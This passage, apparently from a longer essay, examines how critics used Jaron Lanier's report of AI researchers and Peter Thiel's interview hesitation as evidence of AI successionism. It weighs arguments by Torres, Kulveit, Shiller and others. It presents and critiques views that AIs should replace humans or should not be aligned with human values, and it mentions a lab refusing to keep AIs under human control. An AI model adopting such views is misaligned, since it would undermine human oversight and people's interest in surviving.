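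Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. In the essay, the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and global coordination, and AI safety researchers help him without knowing it. Lichtenberg points out that this figure closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, draws on recordings that Politico obtained of lectures Thiel gave in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026. Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting the public's fear of AI. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety, had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

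None of this means Thiel wants humans replaced. He objects to the remedy he thinks AI safety advocates are offering, which he says would lead to tyranny over human beings. Someone could share his fear of world government and still be horrified by AI successionism. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, blocking regulation could make human extinction more likely whatever Thiel hopes for, so his politics may matter more to humanity's prospects than his hesitation in the Douthat interview.

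Neither Thiel nor Douthat appears to have publicly clarified the exchange since. The Spectator's interviewers asked Thiel whether technology would come to the rescue and whether the AI bubble was about to burst, but not whether the human race should endure.

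## How critics used the two episodes, and the replies

Critics have mostly used Lanier's reports and Thiel's hesitation as evidence about other people. Some treat the researchers at Lanier's lunch as typical of the AI industry, or Thiel as typical of its billionaires. Others go further and use the supposed belief in successionism to explain why companies are building superintelligence.

### From prediction to preference

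In the April 2025 essay in Truthdig, Torres accused many people in Silicon Valley of wanting a digital future as well as expecting one. As evidence, Torres quoted Larry Page, Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella, and then Lanier's description of the lunch in Palo Alto. Torres wrote that the opinions in that description were "ethical statements about what ought to be the case".

Torres is right about that, and if the scientists meant what they said, at least a few AI researchers hold a normative view. It is much harder to show that "many people in Silicon Valley" do. By October Lanier himself was calling the number small. Torres couldn't have known that in April, but anyone who repeats the argument now has to address it.

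Torres also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun. But Yudkowsky added that this isn't the choice we face, and Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky opposes building such AIs in the near future. His answer to the hypothetical shows that some technologists would put a good enough AI above humanity, but not that they are working to replace humanity.

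### "Digital eugenics"

Three months later, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres discussed Lanier and Thiel together. The essay starts from Thiel's wish for people to be able to change their hearts, minds and bodies. Torres writes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, whereas transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species to take over. In a Tribune interview that month, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because it aimed to leave the human species behind instead of perfecting it.

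Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the kind of transhumanism that would do away with biology. Its supporters might upload themselves or build autonomous AIs to replace humans. Torres grants that Thiel wants to keep a biological body and doesn't appear to endorse replacement by autonomous AIs. Torres cites Lanier's report and Faggella's symposium as evidence that such replacement is "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. The two episodes therefore support different claims. Torres connects them only at the end, classifying both kinds of transhumanism as pro-extinctionism because both "aim to supplant the human species".

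Thiel never said that he wanted to supplant anyone. Torres infers this by counting sufficiently altered people as another species and expecting that unaltered people wouldn't last long beside them. The comparison with eugenics also goes beyond what Thiel said. His vision and the old eugenics both aim to improve human beings by technical means, but people condemn the old eugenics above all because governments decided who could have children, whereas Thiel spoke of an ability to change. An option for the rich could still turn into pressure on everyone else, which seems a better reason to worry about his vision than its resemblance to eugenics.

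Torres also argues that uploading would kill the person who tried it. If a company made two uploads of you and then deleted one, and both were you, you would be alive and dead at the same time. Since that is absurd, Torres concludes that selves can't be copied and that no upload is you. The example does show that two separate copies can't both be you, but a believer could still say that you survive if there is only one upload. Even if Torres is right, most people who sign up for uploading do so because they expect to live. They may be making a fatal mistake, but that is different from favouring extinction.

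The essay's most useful distinction is between two meanings of "human extinction". Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, while final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Torres warns that someone who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only the final kind, and may count posthumans as "human". Thiel's "Yes" is ambiguous in the same way, but that isn't evidence that he intended the worse meaning.

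In November 2025 Jacobin published an interview with Torres, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, whose introduction doesn't reflect Torres's concession about Thiel. It says that many tech titans, "from Peter Thiel to Elon Musk", hold a worldview in which "digital post-humans" replace people. An editor may have written those lines, but a reader would conclude that Thiel wants a digital future, although he had told Douthat that he would rather have his body.

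### Nick Land and the Palo Alto lunch

In April 2025, Mark O'Connell wrote in The Irish Times that the outlook of the scientists at the lunch was that of effective accelerationism, the movement for building AI as fast as possible, and that it was "clearly derived" from the writing of Nick Land. Land is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Later, in Shanghai, he wrote increasingly anti-democratic work in which AI ends up obliterating human life. O'Connell quoted Land's line that "nothing human" makes it out of the near future.

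Lanier's quoted words mention neither Land nor effective accelerationism. The scientists talked about parenthood and loyalty to future AIs, and they could have picked up that attitude in many other places. Moravec was writing about machine descendants in 1987, before Land's influential years at Warwick. O'Connell uses the same kind of evidence to connect Musk's bootloader post of April 2025 to Land. He says he wouldn't bet that Musk has read Land, but takes the post as a sign of how far Land's ideas have "filtered through". By that standard, almost any talk of AI replacing people would count as Land's influence.

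Tracing the ideas to Land matters because O'Connell associates him with "techno-fascism". Readers who accept the link will probably suspect the young scientists of despising democracy too, though nothing the scientists reportedly said is about politics. O'Connell's own experience is better evidence. While researching his first book in 2014 and 2015, he met many people who held versions of these ideas, which were then niche even among radical techno-optimists. That gives Lanier's account some independent support and makes it more plausible that the ideas have spread, but O'Connell relies on Lanier for how common they are now.

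### What critics found in Thiel's pause

Thiel's critics disagree about what his hesitation revealed. The Spectator's *The real threat of AI is spiritual* described him as "unsure whether humans are worth preserving at all". But Douthat had asked what Thiel would prefer, and the word "worth" makes Thiel's uncertainty sound like a judgement on human value. A writer in Commonweal thought the hesitation showed a "particularly zealous faith in progress", not "genocidal psychopathy". That reading fits much better with what Thiel said next about curing and changing people.

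Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, argues in Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* that Thiel "loves ideas more than people" and treats the survival of the species as an abstract puzzle. He sees no doctrine in the pause, and writes that Thiel hesitated because he was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction". Brock can't know that, and Thiel could equally have been working out what the question meant.

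Brock also cites Thiel's explanation for backing Trump in 2016, that nobody would be mad at him if Trump lost and that he gave Trump a 50-50 chance of winning. To Brock, this is how an investor thinks about a hedge fund position, and it ignores the people who would have to live with the result. This is evidence of detachment about something Thiel did, so Brock's complaint doesn't depend on the pause. One reader replied in the comments that thinking through complex problems together separates us from other animals, and another that some people can't turn this kind of thinking off. Both have a point about conversation, but Brock is worried that Thiel has the money to act on his conclusions.

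Heer generalised from Thiel to other billionaires. His essay is headlined "The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity", and according to the subheading, Thiel "and his friends feel they no longer belong to our species". Heer presents Thiel as a trendsetter whose peers have come round to his worldview. But the views he describes them coming round to are about economic stagnation. Thiel says he debated the subject with Eric Schmidt, Marc Andreessen and Jeff Bezos between 2012 and 2014, and that all three later moved towards his position. Even if Thiel's account is accurate, a billionaire can agree with him that progress has slowed without sharing his hopes for the human body, let alone wanting to leave the species.

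### Why companies keep building

In September 2026 several people at AI companies predicted that AI could wipe out humanity. Wright asked why people continue to build it. Part of his answer was that transhumanism gives powerful people in the industry an "ideological motivation" to build machines more capable than humans, "no matter the risk". He cited Thiel's wavering in his interview with Douthat as an example.

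Thiel is an odd choice because he doesn't run any of the leading AI labs, and in the same interview he was lukewarm about what AI could do. Wright also describes two other explanations that fit the labs' behaviour at least as well. One is competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", and a company that believes this has a reason to keep building even if its staff care deeply about humanity.

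The other is a belief that nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving. Wright points out that the argument from competition depends on this belief, since there is no need to win a race that everyone could call off. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have written that the only real choice is whether "to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Torres traces this belief partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. But Bostrom's conjecture applies only "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", which leaves open whether they could.

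In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres makes the boldest claim about motives, saying that people founded the AI companies to bring about a posthuman utopia among the stars and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If this history is right, belief did shape what the companies did. But the belief was a broad hope for a posthuman future in which many believers expected to take part, so it doesn't follow that the founders wanted autonomous AIs to take over from people.

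TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) states the general principle behind such arguments: "what you believe is coming determines what you feel obligated to do today". "Determines" is too strong, because Yudkowsky would welcome the right kind of posthuman future and wants the labs to stop, while an accelerationist with much the same hopes wants them to speed up. They disagree mainly about whether the AIs that companies are likely to build would be any good.

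To show that successionism affects what a company does, a critic would need to point to a decision that competition, money and fatalism don't explain, such as a lab refusing on principle to keep its AIs under human control. Lanier's scientists said only that they wouldn't have children, and Thiel described no decision about AI. Wright also reports some evidence on the other side. Amodei's essay called for the leading labs to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Someone impatient for machines to replace humans would be unlikely to ask for a delay, though a more careful successionist might want time to make sure the successors were good.

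Other critics distrust the talk of extinction itself. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) calls the AI apocalypse a "hyped-up threat" that misdirects both opposition and regulation. Torres, by contrast, thinks the industry's hopes for a posthuman future are sincere and dangerous. Both criticisms could be partly true, since a company may exaggerate its product's power while some of its employees believe the claims.

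### What transhumanists and successionists can reply

A transhumanist can say that changing human beings doesn't end them. People already alter themselves with vaccines and schooling, and nobody thinks the earlier population went extinct when it became literate and vaccinated. A commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* makes this comparison, suggesting that enhanced people might one day see our limits as we see river blindness, a treatable disease. If everyone alive chose such changes one at a time and lived through all of them, biologists might eventually name a new species, but nobody would have died, and it would be hard to say who had been wronged.

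Transhumanists can also reply that Torres stretches the word "extinction", just as Torres accuses them of stretching "humanity" to cover posthumans. "Extinction" makes most people think of mass death, but Torres applies it to futures in which people might be transformed without dying. This reply is weaker when applied to people who refuse to change. If the altered majority came to control everything, the rest would depend on its goodwill, and a promise that enhancement will be voluntary doesn't guarantee them land, income or a vote.

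Successionists can accept the critics' description of them and deny that it is shameful. Sutton has asked, "Why would we want greater beings kept subservient?" and added that we could rejoice in them as an extension of humanity's own greatness. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues more carefully that resources are finite and at some point might support far better artificial lives than human ones. Parents want good lives for their children, so at that point, Shiller argues, the kind thing would be to "choose that our children be artificial". He concludes that we should then engineer our own extinction. On his argument, people could do this by having no more human children, without killing anyone.

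Lanier's scientists may have meant something like this, which is a more serious position than the phrase "wipe out people" suggests. It still assumes that someone could compare artificial lives with ours. It also barely addresses people who want human children and would go on having them. A policy that works only if everyone follows it would need either universal agreement or force.

A more moderate successionist might want AIs to take only some of humanity's place. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* would be happy to see an improved forest replace many poorer ones, but not every forest on earth, because variety has value too. This avoids the fanaticism of turning the whole universe into whatever scores highest. The analogy is limited, though, because people, unlike trees, have opinions about who replaces them.

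### Relief from a painful thought

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published on the forum LessWrong, examines why the view might spread, not whether it is true. Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on advancing AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they keep working on it. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so they need some way to reconcile their work with those arguments.

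He adds that people feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a future without anything of value, and don't want to end up on the losing side of history. They have also learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that AI could kill them. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort, he argues, because AI developers who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

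Kulveit expects ideas that bring such relief to spread whether or not they are true. People build them from existing attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice against other species, and the thought that AIs are our children. He thinks the pressure is greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI. He doesn't claim that most of them become successionists, and says they more commonly tell themselves that "the good guys" should develop it first or that the risk is small.

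Kulveit's account would help explain why Lanier hears such talk in Palo Alto when most people never do. It would also partly explain the lunch, where young scientists described giving up parenthood, ordinarily a sacrifice, as a moral duty to the future. But it can't explain where the view came from, since Moravec was writing long before anyone had to reconcile a job at an AI lab with the fear of killing everyone. The same kind of explanation could also apply to Kulveit's side, since believing that you are among the few who see a catastrophe coming is appealing too. His account is a plausible guess about why people find the view comforting, but the view could still be correct.

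Kulveit thinks successionists are wrong and briefly gives his reasons in an appendix. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about a succession are "force or trickery", and that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible bet on a replacement. He also accuses successionists of arguing only that some succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the likely ones would be. Shiller's argument is open to that misuse because it applies only once artificial lives really are better, a condition an impatient reader could easily forget.

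### The quarrel over the word "successionism"

In October 2026, after Sigal Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström had both written about AI successionism, Torres objected that the term was "dangerously misleading" because a reader who learns only about successionists may think that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants ordinary humans to continue. Torres points to Altman, who says humans can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and to Amodei, who writes that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Neither is a successionist, but Torres expects ordinary people to fare no better under their plans.

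The warning about what the word leaves out is fair. Someone who fears the end of *Homo sapiens* has reason to ask transhumanists what would happen to the people who stay as they are, and Thiel's interview is a good place to start. The problem with Torres's own term, "pro-extinctionist", is that Torres uses it to classify people by what Torres thinks their plans would lead to. Torres gives Amodei as an example, while granting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

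Torres also acknowledges that the two camps have a major dispute, and that many people the broader term covers "strongly object" to AI successionism. The camps disagree about what AI companies should do now. A transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years needs an AI that cares what humans want, so aligning it with human values is essential. Successionists, as Samuel defines them, think it is wrong to align AIs with human values at all.

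The broader category also includes people who are trying to stop superintelligence from being built. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book pleading with the world not to build it. Torres replied in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that they were "no friends of humanity" and didn't really oppose building it. Torres may be right about what they would welcome in the very long run. But a legislator seeking votes for a ban on superintelligence would look for them among people like Yudkowsky, not among people who think AIs should inherit the world.
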